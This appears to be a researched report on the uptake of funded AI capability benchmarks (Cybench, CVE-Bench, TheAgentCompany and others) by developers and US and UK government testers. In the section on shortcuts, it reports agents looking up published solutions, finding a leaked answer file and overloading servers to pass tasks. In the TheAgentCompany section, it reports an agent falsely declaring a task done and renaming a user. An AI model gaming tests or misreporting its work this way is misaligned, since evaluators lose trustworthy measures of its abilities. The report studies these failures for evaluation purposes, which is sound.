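US AISI thought multiple-choice biology tests were most informative when a model knew much less than experts. For models that matched experts, it recommended studying whether people do better in a real laboratory with AI help. It remained uncertain what o1's scores implied for real-world risk. It also wanted tests of cyberattack skills that Cybench leaves out, such as deceiving people, moving through a network and avoiding detection.

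These reports are good evidence that government testers found the funded benchmarks useful, but weak evidence that the benchmarks influenced a release, because the institutes set no passing score and declined to draw a conclusion about release. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings in time to act on them, but that doesn't show that they did.

### Inspect and the cost of running a benchmark

US AISI ran a modified version of the Stanford team's Cybench. It adapted the benchmark to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for evaluating models, and fixed bugs in some of the tasks.

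Inspect handles the steps common to most agent tests. It sends the task to the model, runs each command the model outputs, returns the result and repeats until the attempt ends. It also keeps logs for testers to read. Without shared software, a tester running five benchmarks might have to learn five systems and then work out whether a difference in scores came from the models or the software.

The savings are greatest when somebody has already converted the benchmark. Inspect's library includes a ready-made version of Rodriques's LAB-Bench. After installing two software packages, a tester can run ProtocolQA on GPT-4o with one line:

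`inspect eval inspect_evals/lab_bench_protocolqa --model openai/gpt-4o`

To test another model, the tester changes the model name at the end of the command. A longer command runs all eight categories, which contain 1,967 questions. FutureHouse kept the benchmark's other questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

The library also has a ready-made version of Cybench. Testers can still use a benchmark that the library doesn't include, but somebody has to convert it first.

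Inspect also doesn't remove the work of checking a benchmark or the computation needed to run the model. US AISI made several trial runs of the biology tools and read the logs to find common errors. It collected 20 answers to each Cloning Scenarios question, or 660 per model, but didn't do the same for SeqQA because that would have required 12,000 per model.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

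After US AISI became CAISI in 2025, it began publishing evaluations that compared Chinese models with American ones. Anyone could already download most of the Chinese models, so the results couldn't affect their developers' decisions to release them.

CAISI's first report of this kind, published in September 2025, covered the security as well as the capability of DeepSeek's models. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, said that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

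CAISI describes both Cybench and CVE-Bench in its DeepSeek report. In December 2025, it published scores on both benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside scores for three DeepSeek models and three American ones.

| Model | Developer | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 49.5% | 42.2% |
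| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 16.7% | 26.7% |

The gaps between models were quite different on the two benchmarks. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were almost level on CVE-Bench, but GPT-5 was 27 points ahead on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking tied with DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench and beat it by 14 points on CVE-Bench. Anyone who saw the results of only one benchmark could easily misjudge how far Chinese models were behind.

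The CVE-Bench scores also aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because CAISI uses its own version, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones.

### Answers on the internet and other shortcuts

In November 2025, CAISI reported that some models had solved tasks in ways the benchmarks' creators did not intend. It used an AI tool to search its old test records, and staff then checked the successful cases.

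CAISI found that agents with internet access sometimes looked up published solutions to Cybench's competition tasks. CAISI had also accidentally left one solution in a file that agents could access, and agents found it. The benchmark counted both as successes, though they were weak evidence of hacking ability.

Unlike memorisation, looking up an answer during a test is possible even if the model's developer finished training it before the benchmark existed. Keeping test questions out of training data therefore doesn't prevent it.

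The effect on Cybench was small overall but varied by model. Hamin and Edelman estimate in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of the Cybench records contained a success of this kind. CAISI found three cases of successful online lookup for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. The three cases would have raised GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points if it had made one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, and by at most 1.5 points if it had made five. Models that are better at finding shortcuts may therefore gain an unfair advantage in comparisons.

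CVE-Bench had a larger problem, affecting at least 4.8% of the records. Some tasks require the agent to take a server offline by exploiting a particular flaw. Several models overloaded the server instead, and the scoring program counted this as a success. The benchmark's creators have since released an updated version that closes some of these loopholes.

CAISI recommends closing loopholes, agreeing on what agents may do in each test, and reading records for signs of cheating. Agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded, so a benchmark that seems sound today may become less reliable as models improve.

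### Cybench and CVE-Bench become "historical benchmarks"

By spring 2026, CAISI had moved on to harder tests. The results table in its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) includes neither Cybench nor CVE-Bench. The cyber score comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform developed by Arizona State University. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score in Anthropic's Cybench tests, solved 46% of these challenges.

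This evaluation also shows why a government might want to choose its own tests. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which included private tests, the gap was about eight months. CAISI had fixed the suite in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks after seeing the results, but its original choice could still have favoured some models.

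In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, listed Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical benchmarks". CAISI no longer reports separate scores for them there, but it still uses old results in its charts of progress over time. These charts depend on a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

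P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models even if they took partly different tests. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success.

On this scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. But on an easy task that V4 Pro solves 98% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.9% of the time, and a tester would need hundreds of attempts to see the difference. Cybench is therefore still useful for placing older and weaker models on the scale, but much less useful for the best ones.

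CAISI still uses some public benchmarks from outside the government. To evaluate GLM-5.2, it converted ExploitBench to Inspect and ran it. Two Carnegie Mellon researchers created ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8 engine. Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%.

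An outside benchmark can therefore still replace Cybench in government testing if it is hard enough. However, none of the replacements CAISI adopted has a known link to the 2023 call.

### UK AISI's own cyber tests

UK AISI relied less on funded benchmarks from the start. For the 2024 exercises, it had 15 public tasks from a student hacking competition and 32 private ones that its own staff and outside experts had written to capture specific kinds of misuse.

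Experts rated each task by the skill it required. Given ten attempts at each task, the upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of those suitable for a technical person without security training and 36% of those suitable for an apprentice with one to three years' experience. UK AISI's staff also gave the model hints to see how much help it needed. In one difficult task, the model found two of three flaws but couldn't exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra hints.

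The o1 report gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results. The upgraded Sonnet scored 46% in the same comparison, so it is unclear whether o1 matched it or scored 10 points lower. With a public benchmark, another team could run the tasks to check.

UK AISI now has narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, as well as "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Agents get partial credit for the steps they complete, so testers can measure progress before any model finishes the attack.

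The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one UK AISI cyber range in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. The later version also completed UK AISI's other range, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. UK AISI responded by starting work on harder tests with active defences.

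Models can evidently outgrow private tests too, so a government needs enough skilled staff to keep replacing them.

The British and American institutes combined the two approaches in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the public ExploitBench and the British range, and reported no Cybench or CVE-Bench scores. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newer model, scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

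Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the range on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. They limited this claim because the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers built for the attacker to find. A high score on the range is more direct evidence of danger than a high Cybench score, but it doesn't show that a model could defeat a well-protected company.

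Governments also need access to a model before they can run any benchmark on it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was apparently withholding Mythos Preview from the European Union, while OpenAI had contacted the EU about early access to its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model. It is unconfirmed whether the EU's AI Office runs any of the funded benchmarks on the models it can obtain.

### The classified American benchmark

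On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) links the order to the abilities of new models, particularly Mythos Preview. Agencies had 60 days to build the benchmark and decide what score would qualify a system as a "covered frontier model", according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*.

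Under the order, the government would ask developers of covered models for access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

Under the order, a result on the classified benchmark can place a model in an official category, and the director of the NSA makes the final decision. US AISI did not say what any Cybench score should lead to in its 2024 tests.

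In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the public can't find out how the agencies set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. She accepts that keeping the benchmark secret could stop adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy should also make it harder for models to look up answers, as they did with Cybench. But outsiders have found errors in public benchmarks, which is a reason to want some independent check, perhaps by researchers with security clearance.

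Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework for voluntary testing was ready by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing advanced American models' hacking capabilities. The White House did not publish the framework. Officials also would not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). As of early August 2026, outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the agencies had built entirely new tests or adapted existing ones, including any that philanthropies had funded.

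## Funded benchmarks with little or no visible use

Eight grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, worth about $8.1 million together, have no known result in a system card, safety framework or government report. Showing that the benchmarks went unused would require searching all of those documents, up to a fixed date, for each benchmark's name. No such search is available for these grants, and five of the eight have no confirmed benchmark name to search for.

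A funded benchmark may have little or no visible use because the project published nothing, or published so late that the models it tested were already old. Other benchmarks may have been used only by academics, or by a developer or government in private.

Three of the grants have a confirmed or likely link to a published benchmark. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) describes the benchmark from Carnegie Mellon. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) probably came from ETH Zürich's grant. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) describes the first benchmark from the Center for Open Science.

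| Benchmark | Grant awarded | Benchmark published | Best score its creators report | Known use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | March 2024 | December 2024 | 30.3% of tasks completed | Listed in an academic survey |
| AutoAdvExBench | September 2024 | March 2025 | 21% of real defences broken | Unconfirmed |
| ReplicatorBench | July 2024 | February 2026 | 76.9% of outcomes judged correctly | Accepted by an academic leaderboard |

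### TheAgentCompany

Xu and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a grant but don't say which one. The link to the funded project is fairly secure, because Graham Neubig led that project and is a co-author of the paper, and the subject matches.

The benchmark tests agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company, in areas such as software engineering, project management, finance and human resources. The agent has a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and can use the company's internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and messages. It can also message colleagues, each played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written profile of the person's job.

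The team chose the setting using a US government database of occupations. They multiplied the number of people in each job by its median salary, looked for jobs with a high total, and dropped those that need physical work, such as nursing. This is a sensible reading of Open Philanthropy's request for consequential tasks. Twenty students, engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks.

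Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points, and the partial-credit score is

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three points out of four scores 0.375, while one that earns all four scores 1. The formula gives some credit for progress but still treats a nearly finished task as much less valuable than a finished one.

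In a later revision of the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3% of the tasks at an average cost of about $4 each. The best score with the older version of the agent software was 24.0%, which was probably the record when the benchmark came out.

Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier. Some of their mistakes were basic. One agent couldn't close a welcome message that covered a web page. Another asked a colleague whom to meet next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. A third couldn't find the right person on the messaging system, so it changed another user's name to the missing person's name.

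Neubig also helped create OpenHands, the main agent software used in these tests, so he was both building and measuring agents, as were some other grantees.

The only known later mention of TheAgentCompany is in the survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), which lists it as a practical way to evaluate automation in companies. The listing shows that other researchers knew about the benchmark, but not that they ran it.

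### AutoAdvExBench

ETH Zürich's grant probably funded AutoAdvExBench, but this is unconfirmed because the paper's acknowledgements don't name a funder. The benchmark covers the subject of the grant, attacks on published defences, and appeared six months after the award. Florian Tramèr, who led the funded project, is a co-author.

The defences protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images to fool the defended classifier. For most datasets, it can change each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of the original.

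Carlini and colleagues wanted to test useful research directly rather than through a proxy. Researchers in this field publish papers about breaking such defences, so an agent that could break them all would already be doing useful research. The team searched hundreds of thousands of papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, which left 51 working versions from 46 papers. The team added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as exercises for a self-study course, with code that is much easier to read.

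| Model | Exercise defences broken (of 24) | Real defences broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 (75%) | 6 or 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 (54%) | 11 (21%) |

Carlini and colleagues give two different counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attacks on real defences. On either count, the model did far better on the exercises than on the real defences.

The team divided each attack into four steps, which shows where the models got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the defended classifier running usably for 31 of the 51 real defences. It could then calculate how small changes to an image would affect the output for 22, carry out a simple one-step attack on 13, and complete a full attack on 11. So most failures came from handling messy code, before the model had tried any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because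 the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

The benchmark has some weaknesses as a measure of danger. Researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, so models might have seen the answers in training. Fooling an image classifier is also quite different from breaking into a computer network. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge both points but argue that the task could give early warning that models are learning to attack other AI systems.

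Two of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one developer had staff who knew the benchmark well. Whether Google DeepMind or anyone else has used it in safety testing is unconfirmed.

### ReplicatorBench

The Center for Open Science took much longer to publish. Its benchmark tests whether agents can replicate findings in social and behavioural science by checking whether a published claim holds in new data. Nguyen and colleagues used 39 papers that human teams had already tried to replicate for a US defence research programme. The claim held up in 20 cases and did not in the other 19.

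The agent reads the paper and searches the web for suitable new data. It then writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the result meets the criteria for a successful replication. The benchmark divides this process into 3,128 smaller tasks. Another language model grades most of them by comparing the agent's work with the human team's documents.

GPT-5 reached the same conclusion as the human team in 30 of the 39 cases (76.9%), OpenAI's o3 in 26, and the smaller GPT-5-mini in 19. Always answering "replicated" would have matched the human team in 20. With so few studies, the gap between GPT-5 and o3 could easily be due to chance.

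The 76.9% figure also overstates how well GPT-5 could replicate a study by itself. Agents were poor at finding data. In the 19 cases where the new data was online, GPT-5 found at least one of the required sources in 12 and all of them in only 3. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the right data for the later stages, whatever the agent had found. In the main test they also supplied the analysis code. When GPT-5 had to write its own code, it agreed with the human teams less often.

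ReplicatorBench came out 19 months after the award. That is slow compared with AI progress, though not necessarily for a two-year academic project involving four institutions. The newest model in the paper, GPT-5, was already six months old when the paper came out.

Open Philanthropy also intended the grant to fund tests of evaluating and conducting research. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), by late June 2026 the team was working on a second benchmark, about whether a finding holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. The tests of evaluating and conducting research were still to come. Penn State, one of the partners, lists 1 July 2026 as the end of its role in the project, so the original grant period seems to have produced one of the three intended parts.

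ReplicatorBench has had some academic uptake. A data-mining conference accepted the paper, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many benchmarks in a standard way, accepted the benchmark. The Center for Open Science says that the leaderboard vets its benchmarks for quality and that developers use the leaderboard, but it doesn't name a developer that has run ReplicatorBench. The leaderboard could at least provide results for newer models, because its staff can test them without waiting for another paper.

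### Three cybersecurity projects

New York University, the University of Maryland and Straumli received about half of the call's cybersecurity money, but none of them has a confirmed published benchmark.

Open Philanthropy names New Foundry as a partner in the New York project. The best evidence of what happened is an application on Manifund, a website where projects apply for funding. In it, the project's leader, Alex Leader, describes the project as a "defensive cybersecurity benchmark" and says former US military cyberwarfare operators built its tools and designed its scenarios. This suggests that much of the work exists, although applicants have a reason to present past work favourably. No publication is known.

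*NYU CTF Bench* (2024), which OpenAI has used for its CTF scores, is easily mistaken for a product of this grant because it also carries the university's name. A different team made it, and it came out in June 2024, a month before the award. Counting it would make this grant, which has no known use, look like one of the most successful in the call.

The University of Maryland describes a plan to create benchmarks that cover the whole process of defending software, from finding a flaw to analysing and repairing it, and to build state-of-the-art agents that do this work. *SecRepoBench* (2025), which tests whether coding agents write secure code inside real software projects, may be one result. It covers only part of the plan, and its connection to the grant is unconfirmed.

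Straumli's cyberattack project has no known publication. The team may have kept its tasks private, for which offensive hacking work gives good reason, or it may have abandoned the project. The Open Philanthropy grant description doesn't indicate which.

### Princeton's and Cambridge's projects

Princeton's software engineering grant went to a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-creator of SWE-bench. SWE-bench, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, tests whether a model can fix real problems that users have reported in open-source software. It came out in 2023, before the grant was awarded in May 2024, so the grant can't have paid for the original version.

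Princeton's grant counts as having no visible use only because nobody has publicly tied a benchmark to it. The money might have supported a later extension of SWE-bench, in which case the funded work could be widely used, or it might have supported something else.

The Cambridge project was meant to test agents on data science over two years from July 2024. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) covers the same subject, but it surveys other people's tests, and its link to the grant is unconfirmed. It found many tests of single steps, such as cleaning data or drawing a chart. A team planning a new benchmark might naturally start by reviewing existing tests, but no benchmark from the project is known.

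### How much could private use explain?

Open Philanthropy said in early 2025 that testers had privately used other tasks from its first round, but it did not name the tasks or the testers. Some of the eight projects may therefore have had more influence than the public record shows.

The statement almost certainly doesn't refer to ReplicatorBench, which appeared a year later. It could refer to TheAgentCompany, which was already public, or to the cybersecurity tasks, since those teams could have shared early versions. A grantee might have been among the outside experts who helped write UK AISI's private hacking tasks, but nothing known connects those experts to a grant.

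Private use is most plausible for the cybersecurity projects, because developers and governments want hacking tasks whose solutions aren't on the internet. A team could give its tasks to one government tester and never write a paper. A developer is much less likely to have privately relied on a test of replication in psychology.

Open Philanthropy could clear up much of this uncertainty by saying which grants produced tasks that a tester ran. It could leave out the tasks themselves to avoid publishing dangerous material. Until it or a tester discloses this, unpublished projects that may have been used privately shouldn't be counted as either failures or successes.

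### Does non-use mean failure?

The 2023 call was meant to inform the debate about how soon agents could do important work, and Xu and colleagues open their paper with that debate.

By that standard, it doesn't matter much that developers haven't reported TheAgentCompany in their safety chapters. No result on bookkeeping or project management would show that a model had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds. The same is true of results on replicating social science. The lack of visible use counts more against the cyberattack projects, because developers and governments were looking for that kind of test.

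A benchmark can also fail to inform a debate. It is unclear who should change their mind because of a 30% score, since a sceptic can point to the tasks that agents failed and someone who expects rapid automation can point to how quickly the score is rising. Xu and colleagues didn't have the resources to test human professionals on the same tasks, so readers can't compare agents with the workers they might replace. They also warn against concluding from the benchmark that any particular job is about to disappear.

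The breakdown by type of work is more useful. It suggests that agents may automate programming before some office work that requires less training. Forecasters could use this specific claim, and later tests could check it. No forecaster or policymaker is known to have changed their view because of it, although such changes would be hard to trace.

AutoAdvExBench is a stronger example of how a benchmark can be worthwhile even if nobody runs it again, because its comparison of exercises with real code helps readers interpret other tests. Someone who saw only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 75% on the exercises would greatly overestimate its ability to attack real defences. The two Claude models also ranked in opposite orders on the exercises and the real code. With so few defences, this reversal could be chance, but it is a reason for caution about any decision that relies on hacking puzzles, including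 those in Cybench.

This defence seems to set too low a standard, since almost every published paper teaches somebody something. A fairer standard would require evidence that a benchmark changed a forecast, a policy or the design of a later test, and none of these three benchmarks is known to have done so. The defence fails for the five projects with no confirmed publication, because a benchmark that nobody can read about can't inform a public debate. Unless their teams publish, those grants can have been useful only in private or through benchmarks that nobody has yet connected to them.

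## What distinguished the benchmarks that were adopted

Of the seven benchmarks with a confirmed or probable link to the 2023 call, three (Cybench, LAB-Bench and CVE-Bench) appear in both developers' reports and government testing. The other four have no known use by developers or governments. Seven cases are too few to show why developers adopt a benchmark, but they are enough to show that some explanations don't fit.

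The table compares the seven benchmarks on nine features that might explain uptake. It leaves out CORE-Bench, RExBench and SecRepoBench because their links to grants are weaker or too little is known about their use. A question mark means the entry is unconfirmed.

| | Cybench | LAB-Bench | CVE-Bench | ML Research Benchmark | TheAgentCompany | AutoAdvExBench | ReplicatorBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
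| **Visible use** | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Subject has a named threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Loosely | No |
| Best result at release | 17.5% | Below humans in all but one category | 13% | Basic results only | About 24% | 21% of real defences | 76.9% |
| Scores can rise gradually | Yes | Partly | Partly | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic grading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mostly | Yes | By another model |
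| Ready-made software | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Human baseline | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | No | None known | As the answer key |
| Early government use | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Authors at an AI developer | No | None known | None known | None known | None known | Two of five | None known |
| Size of grant | $2.94M | $2.95M | $0.80M (probable) | $1.05M | $0.55M | $0.13M (probable) | $1.70M |

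### Subject and difficulty

All three adopted benchmarks test hacking or biology, and OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in both areas. TheAgentCompany and ReplicatorBench test skills that no known framework covers, and AutoAdvExBench is a borderline case. ML Research Benchmark is the clear exception, since several frameworks have a threshold for AI research but no known system card reports a score on the benchmark.

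The match doesn't have to be deliberate. FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to track the automation of science, and developers later used it for safety. In its second call, Open Philanthropy asked for a much tighter match. It wanted teams building cyberattack benchmarks to relate scores to the "operational capacities" of specific threat actors, so that a given score might correspond to what a small criminal group or a state agency can do. None of the seven benchmarks is known to do this, and OpenAI had to interpret CVE-Bench scores itself.

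Difficulty at release explains much less about which benchmarks were adopted. Models initially did badly on six of the seven benchmarks, including three with no known use. Low difficulty could explain the lack of known use only for ReplicatorBench, where GPT-5 already agreed with the human teams on most outcomes.

Gradual scoring doesn't distinguish the adopted benchmarks from the others either. Developers adopted CVE-Bench, which records only whether an attack succeeded, but not TheAgentCompany, which gives partial credit, or AutoAdvExBench, which divides each attack into steps.

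It is also hard to design a benchmark on which scores can keep rising for long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that saturation is most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and number of items. Keeping a test private had no reliable association with saturation. Popularity mattered little after adjusting for age, so heavy use doesn't seem to saturate a benchmark.

Benchmarks with documented flaws were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the flaws may not be the cause. The study is observational, and a benchmark's age partly reflects how much models have improved since its release. Still, the study gives funders little reason to expect that secrecy alone will keep a test useful.

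### Grading, software and human baselines

A program can score all three adopted benchmarks, which matters to a developer with a release date approaching. But a program can also score AutoAdvExBench, which was not adopted, so automatic scoring isn't enough to get a benchmark adopted.

Open Philanthropy expected a "fundamental tension" between such conveniences and its three Cs, but none of the seven teams seems to have given up as much convenience as the funder allowed. None of the benchmarks is known to need human graders, so these cases can't show whether developers would adopt one that needs them.

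Zhang and colleagues tried to make Cybench usable by others. Their system automatically checks that each task still builds and that its solution script still solves it, and another check confirms that the task's server is running. They considered keeping the code private because criminals might use it, but decided to release it, partly because governments often lacked systematic evidence about models' hacking abilities.

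According to *CVE-Bench* (2025), the Illinois team chose 40 flaws to match the scale of Cybench. They supplied each task with containers, which are self-contained packages that run the vulnerable application, and with a working attack that testers can use to check the set-up.

Good software probably helped adoption, but demand for a benchmark can also lead to better software. US AISI converted Cybench to Inspect because it already wanted to run the benchmark. It is unconfirmed how easily an outsider could have run the four unused benchmarks when they came out.

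*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) studies the same issue across safety benchmarks, examining whether adoption is associated with better code, prominent authors or their institutions. No central record shows which benchmarks people run, so the study relies on indirect measures common in research on academic publishing. These could easily miss the uptake that matters for safety decisions. Hundreds of academics could cite TheAgentCompany without any developer using it, while CVE-Bench became important because of a single company's decision.

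Developers don't seem to require a flawless benchmark. *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex came from version 1.0 of CVE-Bench. Later auditing found problems with how that version measured success. Version 2.0 included fixes, and version 2.1.0 replaced one way to succeed, uploading a file of the agent's choice, with a harder one, running code on the target. OpenAI may have kept the old version to compare new models with earlier ones.

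In five of the seven cases, the benchmarks with a human baseline were adopted and those without one were not. Cybench and LAB-Bench had one, while ML Research Benchmark, TheAgentCompany and AutoAdvExBench apparently didn't. The exceptions are CVE-Bench, which developers and governments used without a known human comparison, and ReplicatorBench, which was not adopted even though its answer key consists of human teams' results.

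Baselines are useful because developers can turn them into pass marks. For open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI's pass mark equals its scientists' consensus score, so a model could beat the median scientist and still fail. OpenAI paid for this baseline itself after changing the test's format, which suggests that a missing baseline won't deter a developer that wants to use a test.

A baseline can also be cheap. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how well a group of experts working together does on the Virology Capabilities Test. The grant was about one-eightieth the size of the Stanford grant, and at least five developers have reported the test in some form. It is unconfirmed whether any developer used the group's score.

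### Government use, ties to developers and grant size

Early government use is the only confirmed feature in the table that perfectly separates the two groups, but this is partly circular because government testing is itself a form of uptake. Government use could explain developers' use only if it came first and influenced them.

The order of events is consistent with US AISI having some influence on developers' choices. It ran Cybench and LAB-Bench in autumn 2024 and shared results with Anthropic and OpenAI, and LAB-Bench appeared in three large developers' reports the following spring. But OpenAI based its CTF testing on a different set of exercises even after receiving US AISI's Cybench results. The government and the companies may simply have chosen from the same short list of public tests.

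Of the possible explanations for adoption, having authors at an AI developer fits these cases worst. The Cybench paper lists 27 authors, all affiliated with Stanford. AutoAdvExBench, the only benchmark in the table with authors at a developer, has no known use. Personal contacts could still have helped, though, because affiliations don't reveal friendships, former students or informal advice.

Adoption tracked grant size for the two largest awards but not for the smaller ones. FutureHouse and Stanford received almost $3 million each, and developers used the benchmarks from both. The next six largest grants total about $8.5 million, and none has a known link to a benchmark in a system card. The first Illinois grant was smaller than any of those six.

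None of these features explains why ML Research Benchmark failed to spread. The reason may be that developers adopt outside tests to fill gaps in their own. OpenAI already had CTF exercises and simulated networks, but it used CVE-Bench to measure consistency. Writing biology questions requires specialists that an AI company may not employ, but a company can make realistic tests of AI research from its own employees' work.

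This explanation fits all seven cases, but that is weak support because it was devised after looking at them. If none of the nine features mattered and a coin toss had decided every "yes" or "no", a given feature would have a 1 in 128 chance of being "yes" for all three adopted benchmarks and "no" for the other four. The chance that at least one of the nine would match this pattern is about 7%. Also allowing explanations that require any two features together raises the chance to about 15%.

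The selection of cases also weakens the comparison. Adopted benchmarks are easy to find because they appear in system cards. An unused benchmark can enter the table only if its team published it and somebody can connect it to a grant. The unpublished projects in New York and Maryland covered a subject that developers cared about, and may also have used automatic grading. If their tasks exist and nobody uses them, subject matter and automatic grading explain less about adoption than they appear to.

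### Which benchmarks developers highlight

In a much larger sample, most benchmarks did not spread beyond one developer. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers all 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release.

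A few mathematics, science and coding tests were much more popular than the rest. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, compared with 24.5% for the tenth most frequent benchmark.

LAB-Bench was used unusually widely. At least five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta) have reported results from it, while only about 9% of the benchmarks in the study were reported by five or more of the 11 developers. CVE-Bench looks typical, since OpenAI is the only developer confirmed to report it. But it counted towards a decision to add safeguards, so the number of developers that use a benchmark is a poor guide to its influence.

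The comparison is loose because Baack and colleagues studied press releases and company blogs, and deliberately left out system cards. Developers write announcements to attract customers, so they have little reason to mention how well a model answers virology questions. The study found no benchmark that addressed bias, potential harms or safety. Its figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many dangerous-capability tests developers ran. The figures also exclude benchmarks that no developer highlighted, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a newly funded benchmark will be used at all.

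Baack and colleagues also looked at where the benchmarks' authors work.

| Authors' affiliation | All highlighted benchmarks | Those published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Nonprofit | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The shift was stronger among American and European developers. On the 2025 benchmarks that these developers highlighted, 64.5% of authors worked in industry. Developers had also fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models. Ties to a developer therefore seem to matter a great deal when the developer builds the test itself, though such ties didn't help AutoAdvExBench.

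These percentages count authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors affects them more than one with five. They also don't show who funded each benchmark. Cybench is academic by affiliation, although a philanthropy funded it, and FrontierMath's authors include nonprofit staff, although OpenAI commissioned it. The study therefore can't show whether philanthropic funding became more or less important in 2025.

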